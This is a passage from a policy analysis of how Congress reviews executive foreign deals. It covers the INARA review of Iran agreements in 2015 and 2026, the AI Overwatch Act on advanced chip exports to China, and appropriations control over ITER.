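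The act does have a fast track for a later stage. Once an agreement is in force, the president must certify every 90 days that Iran is complying. If he does not, or if he reports a serious breach, Congress has 60 days to reimpose sanctions with limited debate. In October 2017, Trump declined to certify the 2015 deal but kept renewing the sanctions waivers. Republicans controlled both houses and could have passed sanctions without 60 votes in the Senate. They did not, and the United States stayed in the deal until Trump withdrew in 2018.

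### The votes of September 2015

Obama submitted the deal on 19 July 2015, five days after the negotiators finished. If he had submitted it by 9 July, Congress would have had only 30 days to review it. Because he submitted it later, opponents had until 17 September to block it.

All 54 Republican senators opposed the deal, along with four Democrats: Cardin, Chuck Schumer of New York, Robert Menendez of New Jersey and Joe Manchin of West Virginia. The other 42 supported it. By 2 September, 34 of them had said so publicly, enough to prevent the Senate from overriding a veto. By 8 September all 42 had, so Obama might not need to veto anything.

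| Date | Chamber | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Senate | Cloture on the disapproval resolution | 58 | 42 |
| 10 September | House | Declare that Obama had not complied with INARA | 245 | 186 |
| 11 September | House | Approve the deal | 162 | 269 |
| 11 September | House | Suspend his power to lift sanctions until January 2017 | 247 | 186 |
| 15 September | Senate | Cloture on the disapproval resolution | 56 | 42 |
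| 17 September | Senate | Cloture on the disapproval resolution | 56 | 42 |

The disapproval resolution never reached a final vote in the Senate. The first attempt at cloture fell two votes short of 60, and nobody changed sides afterwards. On 17 September the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, tried to make the Democrats' position uncomfortable by forcing a vote on an amendment barring sanctions relief until Iran recognised Israel and released its American prisoners. He got only 53 votes.

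The House never voted on the disapproval resolution. Its leaders had planned to, but a group of Republicans objected that the 60-day review had not legally begun. Iran had made separate arrangements with the IAEA about inspections and its past weapons research, and Obama had not sent these to Congress. The administration said it did not have them. The Republicans argued that the arrangements were side agreements under INARA, and that Obama could not lift any sanctions because the review had not started.

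Jonas and Davidson think that Congress had expected to see such documents. INARA exempts one joint statement by Iran and the European Union, and this exemption would have been unnecessary if the act covered only agreements that the United States had made. Several Democrats also said on the House floor that they were voting for the act to see the details of inspections. But the act's definition of an agreement mentions only those that include or commit the United States, and in practice the executive branch decided what to send.

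The House therefore held three other votes. In the last, it passed a bill that would have kept the sanctions in place for the rest of Obama's presidency, but the Senate did not take it up. Congress could send Obama a measure only if both houses passed the same text, and the House was voting on different measures from the Senate.

That disagreement probably did not change the result. The House would almost certainly have passed a disapproval resolution sent by the Senate, since 269 members voted against approving the deal, but 42 senators blocked the resolution with a filibuster. Under an expedited procedure like the one in section 123, the 58 senators who opposed the deal could have passed the resolution, and Obama would have had to veto it. Congress would still have failed to override him, because 42 senators and 162 representatives supported the deal, and either group was more than large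 enough to sustain a veto.

### Whether the act gave Congress a real check

Corker said that INARA took "power back from the president", and two former staff members of his committee, Lester Munson and Jamil Jaffer, later wrote that it had given Congress "a real vote on the deal". The act did let members see a non-binding agreement that no other law then required Obama to show them. It also gave them two months for hearings and barred him from waiving statutory sanctions in the meantime.

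Jonas and Davidson argue that all this was mostly for show. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, whereas under INARA, they write, "the default is survival", and opponents need two thirds of both houses to block an agreement. They suspect that some members did not understand this when they voted for the act. They also think the act let Obama claim the legitimacy of a congressional review without having to win Congress's approval, and that more laws like it would give presidents even less reason to submit treaties.

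Opponents need two thirds only to override a veto. More seriously, the argument starts from a treaty that Obama was not going to submit. Before INARA, he could already waive the sanctions on his own authority. To stop him, opponents would have had to pass a law, get it past a filibuster and override his veto. They needed the same votes under the act. Congress had given up its advantage years earlier, when it wrote the waivers, and INARA did not restore it.

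Congress could have required a vote of approval before any sanctions relief, as section 123 does for exempted agreements. That would have ended the deal, because the House rejected approval by more than a hundred votes. But Obama would have vetoed such a bill, and the 39 votes for Johnson's treaty amendment suggest that far fewer than two thirds of the Senate would have voted to override him. Corker's bill, which Obama was willing to sign, got 98 votes.

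The point about legitimacy is harder to rebut, because after voting 98 to 1 for the procedure, senators could not easily complain that Obama had bypassed them when he won under it. Jonas and Davidson's prediction about treaties is more doubtful, because presidents were already submitting far fewer before INARA.

Misztal, who opposed the deal, credits the review's public debate with exposing the deal's weaknesses and making it easier for Trump to withdraw. Ryan Costello of the National Iranian American Council, which supported the deal, similarly says in Responsible Statecraft's *The law that could help Congress kill Trump's Iran deal* that the debate made sanctions relief look like a security threat, which made it politically possible for the next president to end it. Republican presidential candidates would have attacked the deal even without INARA, so the act was only partly responsible.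 But because of the act, a majority of both houses had gone on record against the deal before Obama began carrying out his side of it.

### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by shutting the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The two sides declared a ceasefire in April, and on 14 June Trump announced a deal. He and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, then signed a 14-point memorandum of understanding. Geo News' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) dates the signing to 17 June, while FDD Action dates it to 18 June.

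The memorandum was partly a peace agreement and partly a plan for further talks. An American official read the text aloud to reporters, and Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) printed a transcript. It began by declaring an end to military operations on all fronts, including Lebanon. Accounts of the other points, some of them based on leaked drafts, include these terms:

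- Iran repeated that it would not build nuclear weapons, and agreed to keep its nuclear programme as it was until the two countries reached a final deal.
- The United States would in the meantime impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region.
- The US Treasury would immediately issue waivers for Iranian oil exports and for the banking, insurance and shipping that went with them.
- The two governments would negotiate a final deal within 60 days, or longer if both agreed. It would settle what happened to Iran's enriched uranium and set a schedule for ending all American sanctions.
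- The United States would help develop a $300 billion plan to rebuild Iran's economy. Vice President JD Vance said that Gulf states would provide the money.

Obama's deal left most primary sanctions in place and gave Iran relief only after inspectors had verified its compliance. Trump's memorandum offered the prospect of ending all American sanctions, and it allowed oil sales when Iran had only promised to maintain the status quo.

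Republican leaders in Congress had not seen the text when Trump announced the deal. *Lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said this had not happened before in his time in the job. On 16 June a reporter asked Trump whether he would submit the deal to Congress. Trump said that he had never thought about it, but that he liked the idea and would do it.

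Vance gave a different answer two days later. He said only parts of the deal needed congressional approval and that the administration was "quite confident" it could lift the oil sanctions temporarily without asking Congress. He relied on a Justice Department opinion, which the administration did not publish.

The White House sent Congress the memorandum on 18 June, within the five days INARA allows. But it did not send the other documents the act requires, according to Duncan Hollis and Orde Kittrie, both former State Department lawyers, in Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026). As of 1 July they had found no sign of a verification report or a presidential certification. Vance had spoken of "gentlemen's agreements" with Iran, some of them written, and Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff had reportedly mentioned a side letter about inspections. Hollis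 and Kittrie saw no evidence that Congress had received these either.

On 22 June the Treasury issued General License X, which let Iran produce, ship and sell oil for 60 days and take payment in dollars. If INARA applied, the president could not lawfully waive any statutory sanctions until at least 18 July.

### Whether INARA covered the memorandum

Lawyers had argued about the act's reach before, when Joe Biden tried to rejoin the 2015 deal. The former State Department official Stephen Rademaker expected Biden's administration to say that Congress had already reviewed the deal and need not review it again. Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, replied that Iran had broken so many of the deal's limits since 2019 that any return would amount to a new agreement. The talks failed, so nobody had to settle the question.

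In 2026 the dispute was about the phrase "related to the nuclear program of Iran", which INARA does not define. The Congressional Research Service analysed the phrase on 17 June, before the administration had released an official text, and found two ways to argue that a president need not submit an agreement with Iran to Congress.

One option is to read "nuclear program" narrowly. INARA requires a report on whether Iran could further any military nuclear purpose, which suggests that Congress was thinking of work that could lead to a bomb. An agreement that dealt only with something like a civilian power station might then fall outside the act. This reading would not have helped Trump much, because his memorandum contained a promise about nuclear weapons and provided for talks on enriched uranium.

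The other concerns how closely an agreement must "relate" to the programme. If Iran promises only to negotiate limits on enrichment later, the result is an "agreement to agree", with no nuclear obligation that anyone could verify. The president's lawyers could plausibly say there is nothing to review yet. The Congressional Research Service adds that Congress may have wanted to review this kind of agreement to judge whether Iran had done enough to deserve sanctions relief.

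That argument fits part of the memorandum, which left the fate of the enriched uranium and the schedule for ending sanctions to the final deal. But Iran also agreed, with immediate effect, to maintain "the status quo on its nuclear program". In return, the United States agreed in the same paragraph to impose no new sanctions. Just Security calls this a "freeze for freeze" and concludes that the memorandum easily meets INARA's definition. Hollis, Kittrie and Misztal agree, although Hollis and Kittrie differ on policy towards Iran and Misztal thought the memorandum a bad deal.

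The administration's best reply would probably be that the freeze had no means of verification, so the secretary of state had nothing to assess. But that reading would defeat the act's purpose, because a president would have to submit a strict agreement with inspections but could withhold a loose one without them.

Another possible defence is that INARA freezes only statutory sanctions, leaving a president free to lift those that rest on executive orders alone. Vance may have been drawing this distinction when he said that only parts of the deal needed approval. But the memorandum promised waivers for oil exports in general, and several statutes penalise buyers of Iranian oil and the banks that handle the payments. Jack Goldsmith, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, assumed that the waivers would have to cover statutory sanctions and thought Trump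 had no authority to issue them. Because the Justice Department's opinion was secret, outsiders could not tell which argument the administration was using.

In practice, the president's interpretation of INARA stands unless someone can make him change it. According to the Congressional Research Service, if he decides that INARA does not apply, he can use his ordinary waiver powers immediately unless Congress passes a new law. He doesn't have to report on Iran's compliance, and Congress loses its fast-track procedure for reimposing sanctions. Jonas and Davidson predicted in 2022 that a court would probably dismiss a suit by members of Congress, perhaps as a political question that judges should leave to the elected branches.

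### Calls to enforce the act and to repeal it

Senators of both parties said Congress had to review a nuclear deal with Iran, but many meant a later agreement. In Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say*, Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, looked forward to "the final product". Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, reminded the administration that it had to submit "any comprehensive nuclear agreement". These statements left Trump room to treat the memorandum as a preliminary step.

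Few members had much to gain from a vote. Republican critics of the memorandum did not want to defy Trump, and Democrats who wanted to attack it did not want to seem to favour more war. Edward Markey, who would lead the opposition to the Saudi nuclear agreement that autumn, called on Congress to "review and reject this deal immediately", but Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, urged his party to support it.

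Demands for enforcement came mainly from outside Congress. FDD Action wanted no sanctions relief until the review was over, and pointed out that Marco Rubio, Trump's secretary of state, had confirmed in May 2025 that Congress had a right to review an Iran deal. Hollis and Kittrie asked Congress to demand the legal opinion. Misztal went further and proposed emergency legislation to suspend the president's power to waive sanctions on Iranian exports without congressional approval.

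Misztal thought the memorandum was "probably unstoppable", as he put it in his title, because opponents would need the votes of 60 senators and then two thirds of both houses. His emergency bill would have needed the same votes. He mainly wanted public hearings to expose the deal's faults, and he thought Congress should insist that any future nuclear deal be a treaty.

Just Security agreed that INARA applied and that the promised oil waivers would break it, but argued that Congress should respond by repealing the act, or at least amending it to allow relief during the review. Trump had promised Iran immediate relief in exchange for ending a war. Obeying the law would delay that relief by about 35 days and might end the ceasefire. If INARA were repealed or amended, Congress could still delete the waivers from its sanctions laws, though Just Security thought that would be a serious mistake.

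The freeze constrained the president far more in 2026 than in 2015. Obama's deal gave Iran no new sanctions relief until January 2016, long after the review had ended, so the delay scarcely affected him. A ceasefire may not hold if its main incentive is delayed by a month, and INARA's drafters did not have a ceasefire in mind. They made an exception for an earlier interim deal, under which Iran was already receiving some relief in 2015, but it covers no other agreement.

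But Trump was partly responsible for the conflict. INARA had been law for eleven years, and his negotiators could have timed the oil waivers to begin after the review. They could also have asked Congress for a quick resolution of approval, which would have ended the freeze early. His party controlled both houses, although he would also have needed some Democrats to reach 60 votes in the Senate. An exception for short, reversible relief during a ceasefire would have met most of the concern raised in Just Security. Full repeal would also exempt a final agreement from review, including one that ended all sanctions.

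### What became of the memorandum

The memorandum broke down within three weeks, before the 30-day review would have ended. In early July the United States accused Iran of attacking commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. It launched new strikes and revoked the oil licence (Raufoglu, *US Strikes Iran, Revokes Oil License As Cease-Fire Wobbles*). On 8 July, after the two countries exchanged strikes across the region, Trump announced the agreement was over (The News International, *Trump says Memorandum of Understanding with Iran ‘is over’*, 2026).

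The licence had lasted about two weeks. If Trump had observed INARA's freeze, Iran would have received no relief from statutory sanctions before the agreement collapsed. Control of the strait, which caused much of the trouble, had nothing to do with Congress, though withholding the oil waivers might have ended the ceasefire sooner.

The 60 days for negotiating a final deal ran out on 17 August with no agreement in sight, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026) reported that in late September, American and Iranian officials exchanged messages through mediators at the United Nations, their first such contact since July. Vance later wrote to the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council to propose direct talks. Iran's foreign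 minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the letter positive but saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage".

On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The next day the IAEA reported regular traffic around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran is believed to store uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. Inspectors had asked to check the material as soon as possible.

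In early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less heavily than in the spring, and the United States was blockading Iran's ports, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Araghchi said on 5 December that the June memorandum was still an "available basis" for negotiations, Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reported.

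If the two governments return to it, it would be hard to argue that INARA did not apply to a final deal that limited enrichment. Democrats will control both houses from January and could pass a resolution of disapproval in the House on their own. They would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and 67 to override Trump's veto.

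## Congressional review of AI chip sales to China

Congress has a waiting period to review nuclear agreements and sanctions relief for Iran, but not AI chip sales. The Commerce Department can license the sale of advanced chips to a Chinese company without notifying Congress. In early December 2026 Congress was close to changing this. Its leaders had agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The act would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress review sales of other advanced chips.

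### How the executive branch licenses chips

AI chips do the calculations that train and run AI models. American companies, especially Nvidia, design the best ones. China designs its own but cannot make enough, so US administrations have tried to limit what it can buy.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress delegated much of that power over "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to the executive branch. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which products need a licence for which countries, and it rules on applications together with other departments. Congress does not vote on individual licences. To block one, it has to pass an ordinary law, which the president can veto.

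*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes how Donald Trump's administration used this freedom to reverse course several times. In April 2025 the administration announced a ban on selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the existing limits, but it lifted the ban in July. In December it said it would also allow sales of the far more powerful H200 and a comparable chip from AMD, a smaller American company.

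Under a rule published in January 2026, the Commerce Department would judge each application for a licence to sell these chips to China on its merits, rather than presume refusal as before. Exporters had to certify that their Chinese customers screened users to keep the chips from the military. Shipments of each chip to China could not exceed half of that chip's American sales, and the US Treasury would collect a 25 percent tariff. The generous cap on shipments would have let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what Chinese factories were likely to produce in 2026.

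The department granted H200 licences in May, but the chips brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). By December Nvidia had stopped selling them to China, though it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). China's government was partly responsible for the low sales. It had told companies not to buy the H20 and to pause their H200 orders, and it reportedly made buyers of American chips purchase Chinese ones as well. Up to that point it had done more than Congress to limit the sales.

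### The model of arms sales

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted Congress to review chip sales the way it reviews arms sales. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the president must notify Congress 30 days before approving a major sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Congress can block the sale by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval, which the Senate considers under an expedited procedure. The president can waive the waiting period by certifying that an emergency requires an immediate sale.

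Trump's first administration did this in May 2019, citing tensions with Iran to push through 22 sales worth about $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both houses passed three joint resolutions against the sales, and Trump vetoed all three that July. No Senate attempt to override the vetoes got more than 46 votes.

Khawam counts about 300 resolutions, more than twice the Congressional Research Service's count of joint resolutions, perhaps because he includes other types. He also finds no sale that Congress stopped with a resolution.

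Congress has more influence before the formal notice arrives. The State Department usually tells the relevant committees about a sale in confidence 20 to 40 days beforehand. If a committee's chair or ranking member places a "hold" on the sale, the department generally waits until it has settled its differences with that member. One member can therefore delay a sale without a vote, much as Jesse Helms delayed the test ban treaty. But holds are only a custom, so the executive branch can ignore them. In February 2025 the Trump administration disregarded a hold and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel.

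Copying the formal rules for arms sales would therefore give Congress only the weaker part of the influence it has over those sales. Khawam doubts that an informal system would develop for chips, because the administration opposes the policy that the AI Overwatch Act is meant to enforce.

### What the AI Overwatch Act covers

Mast introduced his bill on 18 December 2025, the same month that Trump approved H200 chip sales to China. He offered a revised text as an amendment to the House defence bill in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) bans exports of some chips and requires a review for others.

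The text measures chips mainly by "total processing performance", which multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The limits apply only to chips that companies design or market for data centres:

- The ban covers chips that score 21,000 or more, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, which is one generation ahead of the H200.
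- The review covers chips that score from 4,800 up to that limit, including the H200. It also covers some slower chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area or move data very quickly. The H20 is probably too slow to qualify on processing, but its fast memory may bring it in.

A chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 falls under the ban if it scores 4,800 or more. This stops Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit just under the higher limit, as it designed the H20 to fit earlier rules. The review would therefore apply mostly to ageing chips, while the ban would cover nearly all the new ones that a Chinese AI company would want.

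The named countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The secretary of state can add others from a list of countries under American arms embargoes. The rules also cover Chinese companies abroad, so an exporter would need a licence to ship chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

The Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence for a banned chip. The text contains no waiver and no exception for emergencies or for exports made under an international agreement. It covers only hardware, leaving AI model weights and technical know-how to other rules.

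### How the review would work

At least 30 days before approving a licence for a chip under review, the Commerce Department would have to send the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee the application and the proposed licence. The notice would have to include:

- the number and type of chips, the final user and the conditions of the licence;
- a certification that the government can verify and enforce that the user has not supported the foreign country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations, and will not do so;
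- further certifications that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to American buyers, erode the American lead in total computing power or harm national security;
- the analysis behind these certifications, and an assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI.

An official who took these certifications literally would struggle to sign them, because Chinese law can require companies to help the security services, and a large sale would almost by definition narrow the American lead in computing power. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush never made the less sweeping certifications that Congress required for nuclear exports to China. But a willing administration could sign anyway, because the text gives Congress no power to reject a certification it thinks is wrong.

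Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution before the 30 days ran out. To leave time for a veto, it would have to send the resolution to the president within about 17 days, or sooner if it wanted time to override the veto. Unlike INARA, Mast's text does not extend the waiting period for a veto or an override attempt.

The notice period doubles from 30 to 60 days if the department submits the notice between 10 July and 7 September. INARA used the same dates but only for 2015, while this rule would apply every year. Mast's text seems to contain a drafting mistake, because it extends the notice period but not the deadline for a resolution, which must still become law within 30 days. The extra month might therefore not help opponents much in August, when Congress is normally away.

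The text would also cancel existing licences for these chips and make the Commerce Department refuse new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". This would give an administration that wanted to resume sales a reason to write the strategy promptly. The act would let American cloud companies that met certain security rules send their own chips to data centres in most other countries without a licence.

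### The House and Senate versions

The bill changed considerably between versions. The table compares Mast's original, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), with the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) and the text Mast offered in June.

| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on the most advanced chips | No | Yes | Yes |
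| Notice before a licence | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expedited procedure | Yes | No | No |
| When the Commerce Department can first change the chip limits | 18 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy |

Mast's original bill let Congress review chip sales much as it reviews arms sales, using the same Senate procedure. The version his committee approved in January 2026 already included a ban on the most advanced chips. The Senate bill includes the ban and a period of advance notice to Congress but no disapproval clause, so Congress could stop a sale only by passing an ordinary law. Mast's June amendment includes both a ban and a congressional review.

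In practice, the House and Senate reviews barely differ. Without an expedited procedure, a joint resolution needs as many votes as an ordinary bill, both to pass the Senate and to override a veto.

The ban gives Congress much more power than the review. A president who wanted to sell Blackwell chips to China would first have to persuade both houses to change the law, whereas under the review a sale goes ahead unless opponents win two thirds of both houses. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, proposed a third approach in August 2025. According to Congress.wiki, a legislative tracker, his bill would forbid exports of advanced AI chips to China, with narrow exceptions, unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving the specific shipment.

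The ban has no end date in either the Senate bill or the June amendment. Both bar the Commerce Department from changing the chip limits for 24 months after it submits the strategy. The department could then raise them without a vote of Congress if a committee of government departments agrees by majority vote, the department consults Congress 30 days ahead, and the change would not harm national security.

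This is probably what press reports meant by a two-year ban. *Tech* (2026), a news report republished by the office of Senator Jim Banks (R-Indiana), said in July that senators had shortened the ban to 18 months. If the strategy arrived in January 2027, a 24-month limit would last until about the end of Trump's term. An 18-month limit would expire in July 2028, leaving him half a year to allow sales.

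### The objections to the bill

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips because export controls would push China into making its own. Sales would bring American companies revenue and keep China dependent on them. China's behaviour gives this argument only weak support. Its government discouraged companies from buying the chips Trump had approved, and a vice chairman of the country's semiconductor association said imports would not weaken its determination to innovate independently. Chris McGuire, a former American official, thought the reluctance was a negotiating tactic. If he was right, China still wanted the chips, but mainly to catch up faster.

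FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) cites McGuire's estimate that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading designer, and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If China had bought three million H200s in 2026, it would have gained more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028. Nvidia's actual H200 sales to China were far lower.

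Sacks also replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the bill an assault on the president's authority. The complaint is fair in that the bill would take away a choice Trump had been using in trade talks, as its sponsors wanted. But it is weak as a constitutional argument, because the president's power to license exports comes from statutes that Congress can change. Congress did so in 1998, after worries about technology reaching China, when it reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

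Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, publicly opposed the bill in early 2026. Nvidia said the Chinese military had not bought its chips. Mast replied that Nvidia wanted to sell to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent". The Defense Department lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, though its main business is games and messaging. Two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned that even chips sold to civilian companies could change hands once inside China, and that American officials would struggle to find out.

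Banks had a different reply for Republicans who did not want to defy Trump. He said in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) that the act would "reinforce President Trump's policy" by writing Trump's own restrictions into law. That is true of the Blackwell chips, which Trump had not allowed Nvidia to sell to China, but not of the H200, because the published texts would cancel the licences his administration had granted for it.

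Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, supports congressional oversight but sees a case for reviewing sales of the most advanced chips instead of banning them. A ban can outlast the reasons for it because Congress is slow to repeal laws. A review process can adapt, and it lets a president quietly withdraw a sale that Congress dislikes. Khawam concedes that review works only if the president accepts Congress's role. The record of arms sales suggests that a determined president would win nearly every formal vote, so members who want to be sure of stopping sales have good reason to prefer a ban.

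### Into the defence bill

Banks had already tried to restrict chip sales through the annual defence bill. His GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. The Senate included it in the defence bill it passed 77 to 20 in October 2025 (Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025)). Nvidia and the White House lobbied against the act, and negotiators dropped it from the final bill.

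The AI Overwatch Act had broader support from the start. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting "present". In the days before the vote, around a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on it. Several said it would let Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, "greenlight" chip sales, although the bill only gave Congress the power to block them. Nobody has established who, if anyone, paid for the posts.

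Banks introduced the Senate bill on 30 April with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other senators from both parties. It went to the Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, could have held it there. In July its supporters found another route when Senate leaders put it in the manager's amendment to the defence bill, a large package of changes that senior members agree on before debate. Two other bills went in with it:

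- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or a similar check on advanced chips sent abroad, to catch smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version by 42 to 0 in March.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips. If they did not adopt their own controls, American controls would apply to companies such as ASML of the Netherlands.

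The defence bill then stalled on 14 July, when Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on it because of its cost and the war with Iran. The House passed its own defence bill that month, mostly along party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

The delay gave the companies time to lobby. In September, industry groups whose members include Nvidia and AMD urged congressional leaders to leave out the Chip Security Act, arguing that it would make foreign customers distrust American technology. Nvidia and AMD also asked the White House to get the chip provisions removed or softened, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Democrats used Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington to demand votes on the bills. Their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of having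 "negotiated away our export controls". A White House spokesperson replied that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

A scandal in November helped the bills' supporters. Press reports described a romantic relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. China denies that she is a spy. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, describing "a developing consensus in Congress" for limiting chip exports. Reuters also reported that Jensen Huang had stepped down, though Faisal still described him as chief executive three weeks later.

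The scandal probably made it harder for Republican leaders to drop the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act at Nvidia's request, as they had dropped the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. Both bills already had support before the scandal. The AI Overwatch Act had cleared its House committee in January with only two votes against it, and the Chip Security Act had done so in March with none.

On 3 December, Huang testified before Scott's committee and acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and that Huang was now claiming to support it. Shortly before the hearing, Scott, the last person whose consent the negotiators needed, had agreed to let all three bills go into the defence bill.

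Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the negotiators might release the text within days. He wrote that the agreed version would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, which they can rent remotely without importing them. The negotiators had softened the MATCH Act to let ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission, which an earlier version had banned. It was unclear whether the review would include an expedited procedure, or whether existing H200 licences would end.

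Both houses still had to pass the bill, and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and to stop the chip provisions at this stage, Trump would have to veto the whole bill. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over other provisions, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

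## Yearly funding for joint projects: ITER and the International Space Station

A joint project that runs on public money needs Congress to fund it every year. Nuclear exports, sanctions relief and chip sales cost the US government little, so a president can go ahead once an agreement survives its review. Congress has twice used its control of funding against ITER, an experimental fusion reactor whose partners now include Russia and China. It pushed the United States out of the project in the late 1990s and withheld nearly all of the American contribution for 2008. In 1993 the International Space Station survived in the House by a single vote. Since 2011 Congress has also used spending laws to keep NASA from working with China.

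### How a spending bill can stop a project

Under the Constitution, no money may leave the Treasury without "Appropriations made by Law", whatever the legal form of the agreement behind the spending. Even money promised to a joint project in an Article II treaty needs an appropriation passed by both houses.

Congress usually passes two kinds of law for a programme. An authorisation sets the programme's purpose and often caps its cost, but only an appropriation provides money. Most appropriations for projects like these cover one fiscal year, which starts on 1 October.

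A president's veto is much less useful in a dispute over yearly funding than in a disapproval review. If Congress leaves the president's project out of a spending bill, he can veto the bill, but he still won't have the money. A simple majority in either house can refuse the funding, and often the few members who draft the bill in subcommittee decide whether to include it.

Congress can also forbid an activity by adding a rider to a spending bill, which is a clause that bars agencies from using the bill's money for that activity. A president can reject the rider only by vetoing the whole bill, which risks a government shutdown. One such bill for fiscal 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), bars spending its money on the Arms Trade Treaty until the Senate approves the treaty.

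A rider expires when the funding it applies to expires. But Congress often misses its deadline and passes a stopgap law, which usually continues the previous year's funding on the same conditions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* follows this pattern and mainly funds "continuing projects or activities". Stopgap laws therefore tend to keep old bans in force and delay new projects.

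### Leaving and rejoining ITER

ITER's designers want to show that a fusion reactor can produce about ten times as much heat as it takes to heat the fuel. The project grew out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. By 1998, the United States had been working on it for eleven years with Japan, Russia and the European Atomic Energy Community.

The partners' agreement to design the reactor ran out in July 1998. The design would have cost about $10 billion to build, so the partners wanted more time to find a cheaper one. The Department of Energy planned to join them in a three-year extension, and two advisory committees had encouraged it to stay involved. The House and Senate appropriations committees warned against signing, according to the American Institute of Physics. On 22 September the new energy secretary, Bill Richardson, signed a one-year extension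 instead.

Congress then cut ITER's funding from more than $50 million in fiscal 1998 to $12.2 million in fiscal 1999, which was meant to pay for finishing existing work and closing the project down. It also told the department not to extend the agreement again without written consent from the House and Senate committees responsible for its programmes and budget (AIP quotes the instruction). This requirement resembled the legislative veto that the Supreme Court had struck down in 1983, so a court might well have refused to enforce it. But the department had a reason to comply, because those committees would also write its next budget. The extension ran out in July 1999, and the United States left.

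The main objections to ITER were its cost and management. Congress was not trying to cut spending on fusion research as a whole. That summer both houses' bills had kept the fusion budget at about $228 million, almost the same as the year before.

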